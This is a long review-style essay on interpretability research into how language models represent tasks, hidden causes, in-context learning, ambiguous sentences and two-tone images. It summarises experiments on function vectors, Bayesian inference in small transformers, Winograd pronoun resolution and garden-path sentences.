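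These experiments test transfer causally, using new prompts that look very different from the original lists. The researchers tested only words that the model got right with ten examples, so the natural ceiling is 100%, and GPT-J's vector scored well below that. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Gemma 3 models when the prompts had no examples. A function vector also identifies only a procedure, such as finding an opposite, and doesn't show that the model represents cause and effect in the world.

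### Features shared across languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a second network, similar to the sparse autoencoder Levinson used, to break the model's MLP outputs into features. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts.

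Features that are active in all three languages could still have different effects in each, so the researchers edited them to check. They suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" also worked in all three languages. The synonym edit took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, so it may have pushed the activations outside their usual range.

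The study's arithmetic example comes closer to a reusable rule. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model must calculate an end time, and in academic citations. In one citation, volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation contains no written sum, so the model must have applied addition without an explicit cue.

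These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. To measure sharing more broadly, they counted the features active in both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap exceeded that of unrelated paragraphs most clearly in the middle layers. This comparison is not causal, but it suggests the antonym example is not a rare exception. English still had a special status, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

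Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on having a dominant language, as that preference might suggest. They trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and its middle layers still had the most multilingual features. A four-layer model did not show the same rise in its middle layers. Performance could differ between languages despite the sharing. Arabic words were often split into small fragments, which the early layers had to reassemble before later layers could use the shared features.

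### Combining the same parts in new ways

A network would need far fewer representations if it could reuse the parts of a sentence or a calculation in different positions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this by describing each input as a set of "fillers" in "roles". In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. They approximated the network's activations with

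E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler's vector, r is a role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b convert the sum into the network's own format. "Cats" has the same vector in every role, and "subject" has the same vector for every noun.

In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's activations at every layer with the output of this equation and left the instructions unchanged. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, accuracy fell by an average of at most 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy was much lower when the equation gave every word the same role, so information about which words were present was not enough to preserve accuracy.

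They then edited individual parts. In −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the representation of 3 in its role and adding that of 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move the word "polite" from a sentence's object to its subject. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the structure. The evidence is weaker for six other language models, because the researchers tested the equation with a separate network trained to reconstruct sentences from the activations, which shows what the models encode but not whether they use it.

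The equation could still have memorised a separate vector for every pair of filler and role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues refitted it without certain pairs and tested it on inputs that contained them. For example, they left out every list with C in third place when refitting. If the parts don't combine systematically, the best strategy for a list with three new pairs is to put the three leftover letters in the three empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six. The equation did much better than random guessing for nearly all the networks, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

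They found reuse within tasks but did not test whether a role vector from one task would work in another. They fitted a separate equation for each task, and task-specific roles, such as "second letter in list x", worked better than general positions.

They also withheld the pairs only from the equation, while the networks had trained without this restriction. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network might represent familiar combinations systematically but still fail on new ones. Testing that requires withholding the combinations from the network's training, as Mohammadpour and Franke did with their held-out context.

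## Inferring a hidden cause from a few observations

Mohammadpour and Franke withheld from training the inference from two effects to their common cause. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in log-odds, which for rain are the natural logarithm of P(rain) / P(no rain). The log-odds start at 0 because it rains on half of all days. Each effect matches the weather 80% of the time, so a wet street adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a dry street subtracts the same amount. Likewise, seeing umbrellas adds 1.39 and seeing none subtracts it.

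| Observed | Log-odds of rain | P(rain) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wet street | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Wet street and umbrellas | 2 ln 4 = 2.77 | 0.94 |
| Wet street, no umbrellas | 0 | 0.50 |

One effect is also evidence about the other. After a wet street alone, the probability of umbrellas is 0.68, the share of days on which the two effects agree. More generally,

2P(umbrellas) − 1 = (2 × 0.8 − 1) × (2P(rain) − 1)

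so the probability of umbrellas never rises above 0.8, even when rain is certain.

### Combining a withheld pair

Mohammadpour and Franke trained their 45 transformers on groups of three symbols, one for the cause and one for each effect, in random order. All three symbols in a group came from the same context, and a delimiter separated the groups. The networks were tiny, with two layers, one attention head per layer, a 16-dimensional residual stream and 4,051 parameters.

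The networks' predictions were about ten times as far from the Bayesian probabilities on the withheld cases as they were overall, but still much closer than a random baseline. The networks were particularly good at predicting that the cause would come next, but less exact about its value. They had also learned which variables depend on which. Swapping the first two symbols of a group made almost no difference to the prediction. Once the cause had appeared, changing one effect barely altered the prediction for the other, while changing the cause shifted it by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

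The choice of checkpoints may make these results look better than they should. For each network, the researchers kept the training checkpoint whose predictions came closest to Bayes' rule, averaged over the contexts. If that average included the withheld cases, this choice favoured checkpoints that happened to generalise.

### How the networks count evidence

The networks start by giving each symbol a learned vector. After subtracting the average for its context, Mohammadpour and Franke could split this vector into three parts:

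symbol = variable + value + interaction

The variable part is the largest and distinguishes the cause from each of the two effects. The value part distinguishes the two values a variable can take, such as rain and no rain. The interaction part is small and mostly adjusts the value for the cause. The contexts shared no symbols, but their vectors were arranged the same way, including in the held-out context. This gives the network a way to treat an unfamiliar pair of effects like the familiar ones.

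Only one of the two attention layers was useful, and its weights depended on position alone. It roughly averaged the current symbol's vector with the previous one. The three variable parts in a context sum to zero, so averaging any two gives a vector that points directly away from the third. Later steps can use this direction to identify which variable is still missing.

Averaging the value parts gives an incomplete belief about the cause. If the two possible values are +1 and −1, two effects that disagree correctly average to 0. But two effects that agree on +1 average to +1, the same as a single +1 effect, even though the correct probability is 94% after two and 80% after one. While the cause is hidden and at least one effect has appeared, the correct log-odds take five values (−2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 units), but the average takes only three.

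The network recovers the count in its final normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size before they reach the output. The average of two variable parts is only about half as long as a single one, so the activations shrink after a second effect. Dividing by this smaller size makes the belief larger. If the variable part made up nearly all of the activations' size, the belief would double, as Bayes' rule requires. In the trained networks, the normalisation produced most of the increase.

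In the held-out context, the log-odds were correct after one effect. After two effects that agreed, they should have doubled but fell short. The activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts because several components were slightly misaligned. The networks therefore transferred the method to the new context but did not fully calibrate it.

### Editing the belief and checking both consequences

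If the belief coordinate works like a belief about a common cause, editing it should change the predictions for both the cause and the unseen second effect. In the context with a strength of 0.8, an edit that raises the probability of the cause from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise the probability of the second effect from 0.68 to 0.76. A direction that only favoured symbols with the matching value could raise the second effect's probability above its limit of 0.8.

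Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts to the coordinate just after the useful attention layer. After one effect, each unit added shifted the cause's log-odds by slightly less than one effect's worth of evidence. After two effects, it shifted them by more, in line with the normalisation. The prediction for the second effect followed the Bayesian relation across the range of edits, most closely in the context with the strongest connection. This is good causal evidence because a single edit had two consequences of different sizes, and the researchers could calculate how the two should be related.

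This result doesn't show that the networks discovered which way the causal arrows point. A chain from one effect through the cause to the other effect can produce exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two graphs. The cause was also hidden only part of the time, since it appeared as a symbol in every group. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest studying causes that the network never observes, and caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models.

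### In-context learning as inference

A prompt with a few worked examples poses a similar problem for a large model. The examples are the effects, and the task that produced them is the hidden cause. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this is how in-context learning works, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt gives Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, GPT-3 continues a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". On their account, the model infers the "concept" behind the examples, which here is something like a short biography, and predicts accordingly:

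P(output | prompt) = the sum, over concepts, of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Next-token training would reward this skill because the sentences of a document usually share a concept, and inferring it helps to predict the rest. Prompts are unusual documents, however, because they jump between unrelated examples. A biography that mentions a nationality usually moves on to an occupation, while the prompt moves on to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect model of the training data still infers the right concept as examples accumulate, if the evidence within each example outweighs the error caused by the jumps. Longer examples therefore help, even when only the question is longer.

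One study tested whether networks can infer a hidden concept from examples in a prompt, using training documents generated by five hidden Markov models, one per concept. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training documents had only one concept, and in-context learning also failed when the networks trained on random transitions, which included every possible pair of symbols. The networks therefore needed experience of inferring concepts, and exposure to varied sequences was not enough. In-context learning also failed on new concepts, so the networks could select a structure they had learned but could not construct one from the prompt.

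That failure may have been due to the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks directly. Each prompt listed up to 16 examples of the form

y = w · x + noise

where x and w contain eight numbers each. The latent variable w stayed the same throughout a prompt, and during training it came from a fixed set of M vectors.

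They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The training-set predictor assumes that w is one of the M training vectors, and takes an average in which each vector has a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression instead assumes that w could be any vector from a normal distribution, and estimates it as

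ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Suppose x and w are single numbers, the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and the new examples come from a line with a slope of 2.2. With enough examples, the training-set predictor's estimate approaches 3, the closer of the two training slopes, while the ridge regression estimate approaches 2.2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the training-set predictor and did poorly on new tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks generally moved them towards the training-set predictor. Above it, more training moved them towards ridge regression, even though the training-set predictor would have achieved a lower training loss. With an intermediate number of training tasks, they also did better on new tasks than a training-set predictor that blurred tasks together by the best possible amount,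 so they were not simply blurring together tasks they couldn't tell apart.

Ridge regression is Bayes' rule with a broader prior, although Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian. The networks could handle new tasks because they departed from the prior that their training tasks implied. This is encouraging for reuse, since a network doesn't need to see every possible case. However, the new tasks had the same linear form as the old ones, and it is unclear how to count the "tasks" in ordinary text.

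### Does the order of examples matter?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the theory in a different way. Suppose a model sees the results of several coin tosses, whose order doesn't matter. It should give the same probability of heads for the next toss as for one several tosses later:

P(toss n + 1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n + k is heads | first n tosses)

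The martingale property implies that a model can't learn anything about a coin's bias, on average, by generating extra tosses itself. For example, someone who starts by treating all possible biases as equally likely and sees seven heads in ten tosses should predict heads with probability 8/12, or 2/3. Imagining one more toss raises this to 9/13 if it is heads and lowers it to 8/13 if it is tails. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before the imagined toss.

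Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using synthetic data from a known source. The property held over short continuations, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. If a drug company used a language model to fill in the missing patients of a half-finished trial, the predicted result could depend on which patient the model filled in first.

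They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The results count strongly against exact Bayesian inference about a fixed source, which is the case the experiments were designed to test, but they don't seem to rule out Bayesian inference in general. The martingale property follows from Bayes' rule together with the assumption that the source doesn't change and order doesn't matter. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for changes in the source could violate it, and such changes are common in text.

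Order sensitivity is also compatible with nearly Bayesian performance. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reports predictions closer to Bayesian ones than to those of a method that fits only the observed data, especially where data were scarce. Awada traces the order effects to positional encoding, which gives a transformer information about each token's position. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and uses it to describe the effects of both prompt examples and activation steering. The martingale test requires a model that can generate continuations from its own predictions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) builds two variants of a decision-making transformer that can do this, because the original could not.

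### Retrieving a schema and filling its slots

A model has to do more than infer a known concept when the prompt contains symbols it has never associated with that concept. Suppose a model has learned to reverse lists of the letters A to E, and the prompt reverses a list of new symbols. No stored concept predicts those symbols, so the model can't find a suitable one by applying Bayes' rule. It also has to work out which new symbol belongs in which place.

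Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, studied this in clone-structured causal graphs, a relative of hidden Markov models. Each hidden state always emits the same symbol, but one symbol can have several hidden states. "Bank" can have separate states for rivers and robberies, for example. The transitions between states form a schema, with slots that particular symbols fill. "Rebinding" leaves the transitions alone and changes which symbols fill the slots:

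1. The model finds anchors, which are symbols such as brackets that it predicted confidently and that did appear.
2. It finds slots where it confidently predicted one symbol but another appeared.
3. It reassigns only those slots, choosing the symbols that best explain the whole prompt.

Inferring the schema and filling its slots help each other. Suppose the prompt turns p q r into r q p. The brackets fit both a schema for reversing the list and one for moving its last item to the front. Under the reversing schema, p, q and r can each keep a single slot throughout. Under the moving schema, the output should be r p q, but the second item in the prompt's output is q, not p. The reversing schema therefore explains the prompt more consistently.

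The model learned 13 operations on lists and matrices, and with enough hidden states it could apply them to new symbols after one example. Without rebinding, it did not find the right schema even when given a complete example. On the data from Xie and colleagues, where the symbols were familiar, the model only had to select a concept, but it failed on unseen concepts, as the transformers had. It could also learn a new English word from a single sentence. After a sentence saying that nobody had found life on other "terras", it used "terras" for planets in a sentence about the sun. The researchers show only five examples of this kind.

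This resembles what a reader does with a schema, and it separates inferring a hidden cause from binding new symbols, which a test could easily confuse. The transformers in the common-cause experiment didn't have to bind new symbols, because they already had learned vectors for every symbol in the held-out context. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that transformers store templates combining positions and content, and use attention to fill them from the prompt, but they did not test this in a transformer.

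### Building the latent variable in

If in-context learning works by inferring the right latent variable, forcing a network to infer it should help. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary transformers with "explicit" models that have two parts. One part compresses the examples into a short vector, and the other answers the question from that vector, without access to the examples. An ordinary transformer can take a shortcut by finding the examples most similar to the question and averaging their answers. The bottleneck in the explicit model is meant to prevent this shortcut.

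The tasks included regression, classification, visual puzzles, a game of stones and potions, and data on the effects of switching off genes. All the models did well on inputs like those in training. For regression and classification, the researchers also drew questions from a distribution three times as wide as the one used in training. For the other tasks, they tested new combinations of familiar latent parts, such as sets of genes that had not appeared together in training.

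The explicit models did no better than the ordinary transformers. In regression, every model became much less accurate, though the ordinary transformers' accuracy fell slightly less. In classification and on the new combinations, all the models generalised fairly well, so the bottleneck could have improved the results only a little.

Mittal and colleagues then tested which part of the model was at fault. In most tasks, a linear probe could recover the true latent variable from the bottleneck, and training the bottleneck directly to represent that variable brought almost no improvement. But when they replaced the second part of the model with the true formula, such as multiplying x by w in linear regression, most of the problem disappeared. The explicit model had inferred the right w but had not learned a rule for using it that worked outside the training range.

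Nonlinear regression was an exception. Its latent variable was the full set of weights of a small neural network, and the true formula performed poorly, probably because the examples didn't determine those weights well enough.

The result also shows that a model can pass an intervention test and still generalize poorly. When Mittal and colleagues used distributed alignment search to edit the bottleneck, the model made the predictions that the new latent value should produce, so it did use the variable, yet it failed on distant questions. Their regression test may have been particularly hard on the second part of the model, because it changed the range of x but not the distribution of w. Unfamiliar values of w would have made the inference harder. They also trained every model from scratch, so the study doesn't show what happens in large pretrained models.

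A built-in latent variable can also help a network learn related tasks in sequence. In *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added a separate Bayesian procedure that infers which context is active and gives the network a vector for that context. They trained the network on four curves in turn, each the sum of a shared curve and one of its own. It learned later curves faster than a system with a separate network for each curve, and forgot earlier ones far less than an ordinary network. When the researchers disconnected the context vector, the network produced the shared curve, so its weights had stored what the contexts had in common. The procedure for inferring the context, however, was supplied by the researchers rather than learned.

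### Curved beliefs in a large model

A pretrained language model has no part designed to hold beliefs, so researchers have to find them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, which makes its prediction easy to compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. The prediction looked more like a smooth bell curve than the 100 numbers did, which suggests that the model had a prior in favour of normal distributions.

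When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve. Probes distinguished the means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe fitted to one part of the curve worked only on nearby parts.

The curvature affects steering. To move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to one of 500, the usual method goes halfway along the straight line towards the activations for 700:

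h′ = h₃₀₀ + 0.5 × (h̄₇₀₀ − h̄₃₀₀)

The midpoint of a straight line between two points on an arc doesn't lie on the arc. The linearly edited model predicted a mean of about 500, but its predictions were spread far too widely. Editing along the curve also moved the mean, but kept the spread much closer to 100. So when a linear edit seems to change a belief imprecisely, it may have targeted the right variable but moved the model outside the region where its normal beliefs lie.

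These experiments do not show whether the curves represent beliefs about the hidden mean and standard deviation or only the probabilities of the next number. With long lists, each pair of mean and standard deviation corresponds to one distribution over the next number, so a model that represented only that distribution would produce much the same curves. The belief-state experiments with Mess3 had the same weakness.

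The model's response to a change in the source is more revealing. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean to 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, while its predictions first became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An ideal observer who assumed a single fixed source would average over the whole list, so after 300 new numbers it would predict a mean of only 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. The model was therefore not inferring the parameters of a fixed source. The martingale test also assumes a fixed source. When the mean switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adjusted faster each time, so it may have begun to infer the pattern of switching as well.

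Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families, but only for lists of numbers. Ordinary language rarely has a hidden quantity as easy to define and vary as a mean.

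## Resolving ambiguous sentences and images

Ambiguous sentences make it easier to test how a model interprets natural language, because the researcher needs to know only which of two readings is right. Usually, two sentences differ in one cue that reverses the reading. The researcher measures which reading the model favours, then edits its activations to find how the cue produces that preference.

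In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. If "successful" is replaced with "available", "he" refers to George. Grammar allows either man in both sentences, so the reader has to use knowledge about phone calls to work out who "he" is. Researchers call these Winograd sentences, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

### From the cue to the pronoun

In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) built 200 such pairs to test whether transformers form something like a reader's situation model. Most of the models they tested were masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so they can use a cue that comes after the pronoun. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two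 candidates in its place.

A model passed the strict test if it preferred the right candidate in both sentences of a pair. It passed the weak test if changing the cue shifted its preference in the right direction. For example, a model that finds Paul three times as likely as George with "successful", and twice as likely with "available", passes only the weak test.

| Model | World knowledge, strict | World knowledge, weak | Grammar only, strict |
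|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 51.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3% | – | – |
| People | 94.1% | – | – |

Random guessing would pass the strict test 25% of the time, so BERT's 15.5% means it usually picked the same candidate whatever the cue. GPT-4 and the human participants answered a question about the whole sentence instead of filling a gap, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

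The researchers then looked inside ALBERT, using the 58 pairs that it got right in both the world-knowledge and grammar versions. They swapped the vector of one token at one layer between the two sentences of a pair, and measured the effect as

E = (preference before the swap) / (preference after the swap)

where "preference" is the probability of the right candidate divided by that of the wrong one. If Paul goes from four times as likely as George to half as likely, E is 8.

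Swapping the cue word's vector in the early layers switched the model's prediction. This effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12, where swapping the two candidates' vectors started to affect the prediction. The information had apparently moved from the cue to the candidates. When the two sentences differed only by a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available", the swaps had no significant effect, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain the result.

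ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has only 64 distinct attention heads. For 23 of them, swapping that head's output alone significantly changed the model's preference between the candidates in at least one layer and position. Heads 8 and 11 carried information from the cue to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma, and heads 45 and 53 then carried it to the candidates. In the last layer, head 60 attended from the hidden pronoun to one of the candidates. This order is only approximate, and swapping one head at a time can miss a head if another head does the same job.

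To test whether the same heads resolve pronouns when world knowledge isn't involved, Yamakoshi and colleagues made a version that grammar alone could settle. They changed "Paul" to "They" and hid the last word, so that only "weren't" or "wasn't" showed who the pronoun referred to. In this version, information went more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun, and swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect from about layer 7. Several heads, especially in earlier layers, that mattered for the world-knowledge sentences had no detectable effect.

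The comparison shows that ALBERT processes the two kinds of cue at least partly by different routes. It is weaker evidence for a situation model, because the cues differ in other ways too. "Weren't" is right next to the pronoun and indicates only number, while "successful" comes later and the model has to relate it to an earlier verb. Even a purely associative model might need a longer route for the second cue.

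*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) takes a similar approach to another kind of reference, examining attention heads to find out how language models represent and retrieve singular and plural entities. This helps explain how a model tracks who is being discussed, but a model could do this well without representing what a phone call involves.

### Ruling out word associations

A model can choose the right referent without representing the situation. If something "was tasty", it was more likely a pie than a boat, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Yamakoshi and colleagues checked for this by choosing the candidate whose initial vector was more similar to the cue word's. Of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right on the strict test, this method solved only 9 or 10, depending on the similarity measure.

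That makes a direct association between the cue and the answer an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but it doesn't rule out associations with other words. For example, "successful" is associated with "tried", so a model could pick the subject of "tried" without representing a call or its outcome. Yamakoshi and colleagues accept that a very minimal situation model might be enough to resolve pronouns, and they leave open whether the circuit they found counts as a real situation model.

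One of their examples could support a harder test. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was empty", "it" refers to the bottle, but if "empty" is replaced with "full", "it" refers to the cup. If the water is poured from the cup into the bottle instead, both answers reverse, although the sentence contains the same words. A model that relies on an association between "cup" and "full" will fail half of these cases. Removing the first half of the sentence is also informative, because any preference that remains can't depend on the pouring.

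As in the common-cause experiment, the best evidence would come from an edit with more than one predictable consequence. A researcher could change the activations so that the model treats the cup as the source of the water. If the model represents the situation, it should then change its answers about both which container was empty and which one now holds the water. If the edit changes only how the model interprets the pronoun, it might have acted on a mechanism for choosing between two nouns.

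### Sentences that mislead at first

Readers of a Winograd sentence have the cue before they need to choose an interpretation, whereas a garden-path sentence encourages one interpretation and then rules it out. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", the bill must be the subject of a new clause, and the sentence doesn't specify what the politician signed.

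In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used a model's next-word predictions to measure which reading it favours. A comma after "bill" fits the tempting reading, and "was" fits the other. They also studied sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long". They used 24 sentences of each type, with variants whose verbs allow only one reading. For example, "arrived" can't take "the bill" as its object.

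The small model Pythia-70M adjusted its predictions in the right direction for these variants. But even with "arrived", it gave a comma and "was" about the same probability. Hanna and Mueller suggest that this is partly because writers normally put a comma after "arrived" in such a sentence.

They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected the choice, identifying 65 for the "politician" sentences and 155 for the "guitarist" ones. Most of the features in the early layers just detected particular words. Even a feature for "the" affected the preferred reading, although "the" is equally compatible with both. Later layers contained features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, which do distinguish the readings.

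To test the grammatical features, the researchers switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill". They also moved the signal for the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". The model now preferred "was". The opposite kind of edit made it prefer to end the "guitarist" sentences after "song". Editing the same number of random features had no effect in either case.

The researchers had selected these features for their influence on the next word, so editing them would be expected to have some effect. The direction of the effect is better evidence. The researchers had labelled each feature by looking at ordinary text in which it was most active, and the edits changed the reading in the way the labels implied.

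However, the selected features don't account for the whole mechanism. Hanna and Mueller calculated how much of the model's preference these features could reproduce alone, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.20 for the "guitarist" sentences and 3.48 for the "politician" sentences. The second score is presumably so high because the selection left out features that normally weaken the preference.

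### Whether the model keeps both readings

A model that gives some probability to both a comma and "was" might still represent only one reading. Hanna and Mueller therefore checked which grammatical features were active while the sentence was still ambiguous. On average, more than half the features for each reading were active. At least some sentences must have activated features for both readings, because otherwise the two averages would add up to at most 100%.

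Probes for grammatical relations also gave both readings moderate probability in every layer but the last. This is weaker evidence that the model keeps both readings, because a probe would also split its probability if the model had settled on one reading but the probe couldn't detect which. Keeping both readings is the right strategy for prediction, as it was for Othello openings that could belong to two games, but a model that does this may not be able to recognise that a sentence is ambiguous.

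Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a model uses the same features to answer questions about a sentence. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed the boy, but people often say that the boy fed the chicken. Pythia-70M couldn't answer questions about such sentences. The larger Gemma-2-2B got 83.3% right for the "guitarist" type and 70.9% for the "politician" type, compared with 50% for guessing on either.

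Gemma had features that separated the two readings and used them to continue a sentence, but almost none of these features were important for its answers to comprehension questions. The overlap was 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other, and editing the earlier features barely changed its accuracy. Many of the features that did matter for the answers simply made "Yes" more likely, and were active on phrases such as "Of course".

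The method may explain some of this gap. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that standard sparse autoencoders treat the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens, although a model's activations depend heavily on the preceding text. They propose splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new.

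The researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B with sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who do it. Grouping the words by their standard features suggested the misleading phrase "the old man", while grouping them by the predictable part of the activations matched the correct reading. They also compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 clear ones, such as "The sailors man the boat". Similarities between the subject, verb and object were nearly the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable part, but differed sharply in the standard features.

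This suggests that standard features can miss grammatical structure that the model encodes. But Gemma reads from left to right, so its activations at "man" can't depend on "the boat". The correct reading must either appear later or, as Lubana and colleagues argue, be one of several that the model keeps open at "man". The result of the larger test may also have a less interesting explanation, which is that the predictable part changes slowly from word to word, and this could make its similarities look alike in almost any pair of short sentences. The researchers didn't edit the activations for these sentences, so the result doesn't show that Gemma uses the structure.

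### Small changes to familiar examples

Textbook examples of ambiguity are common online, so a model may have memorised their explanations. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) made slight changes to 40 ambiguous sentences to produce a set of 1,529. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" can mean that either of them had the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but "book" removes it, because people don't see with books.

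They asked four open models of about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. On sentences with this kind of grammatical ambiguity, average accuracy ranged from 36% for Mistral to 52.5% for Gemma, which answered yes almost every time. Human annotators largely agreed, so the question was reasonably clear.

Linear probes did much better, distinguishing ambiguous from unambiguous sentences at the last noun with at least 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. But the researchers fitted them to only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, in which the answer depends largely on whether that noun is something to look through. The probes may therefore have detected optical instruments rather than ambiguity. Fitting a probe to the noun's initial vector, before the model has processed the sentence, would test this.

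Karamolegkou and colleagues found evidence that suggests memorisation. When asked to explain a sentence's two meanings, models sometimes repeated the explanation of the original sentence after a word had changed. The activations for both ambiguous and unambiguous variants also clustered around those for the original, but this is weaker evidence because sentences that differ by one word would probably have similar activations anyway. These results are a good reason to test models on new sentences and to change the details that determine the answer.

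### Images that become clear after a hint

The closest visual equivalent is a Mooney image, a photograph reduced to patches of pure black and white. People often can't tell what one shows until they see the original photograph, and then they recognise it easily. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, the effect can last for months or even a lifetime. The image hasn't changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer has learned.

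In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing a photograph helps people interpret a two-tone version of it, in 72 children and 13 adults. Before seeing the photographs, adults named 63% of the two-tone images correctly and 4- to 5-year-olds named 26%. Everyone then saw the photographs and pointed to details in the two-tone versions, such as a panda's nose. Adults did this equally well whether or not they had recognised the image at first. The youngest children benefited much less from seeing the photographs, and often pointed to a shape that looked right but was in the wrong place.

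The researchers also tested three convolutional networks, an older type of vision network that applies small filters across an image. All three had trained on the same 1.3 million photographs. If they could use what they had learned the way adults do, they should have done better on two-tone versions of those photographs than on two-tone versions of new photographs.

None of them did. A separate group of adults found the two sets about equally hard, so a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The best network, NASNet-Large, performed about as well as the 4- to 5-year-olds who hadn't yet seen the originals.

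People took a slightly different test. The adults had just watched each photograph fade into its two-tone version, while the networks had seen the photograph among more than a million others and had no way of linking the two. Milne and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't assess the effect of a cue on the networks. A closer comparison would use a model that accepts several images at once, and give it either the matching photograph or an unrelated one before the two-tone image. *MooneyMaker* (2026), a software package for creating two-tone images, could help. Its techniques for making the images harder to recognise at first also increased the benefit people got from seeing the original.

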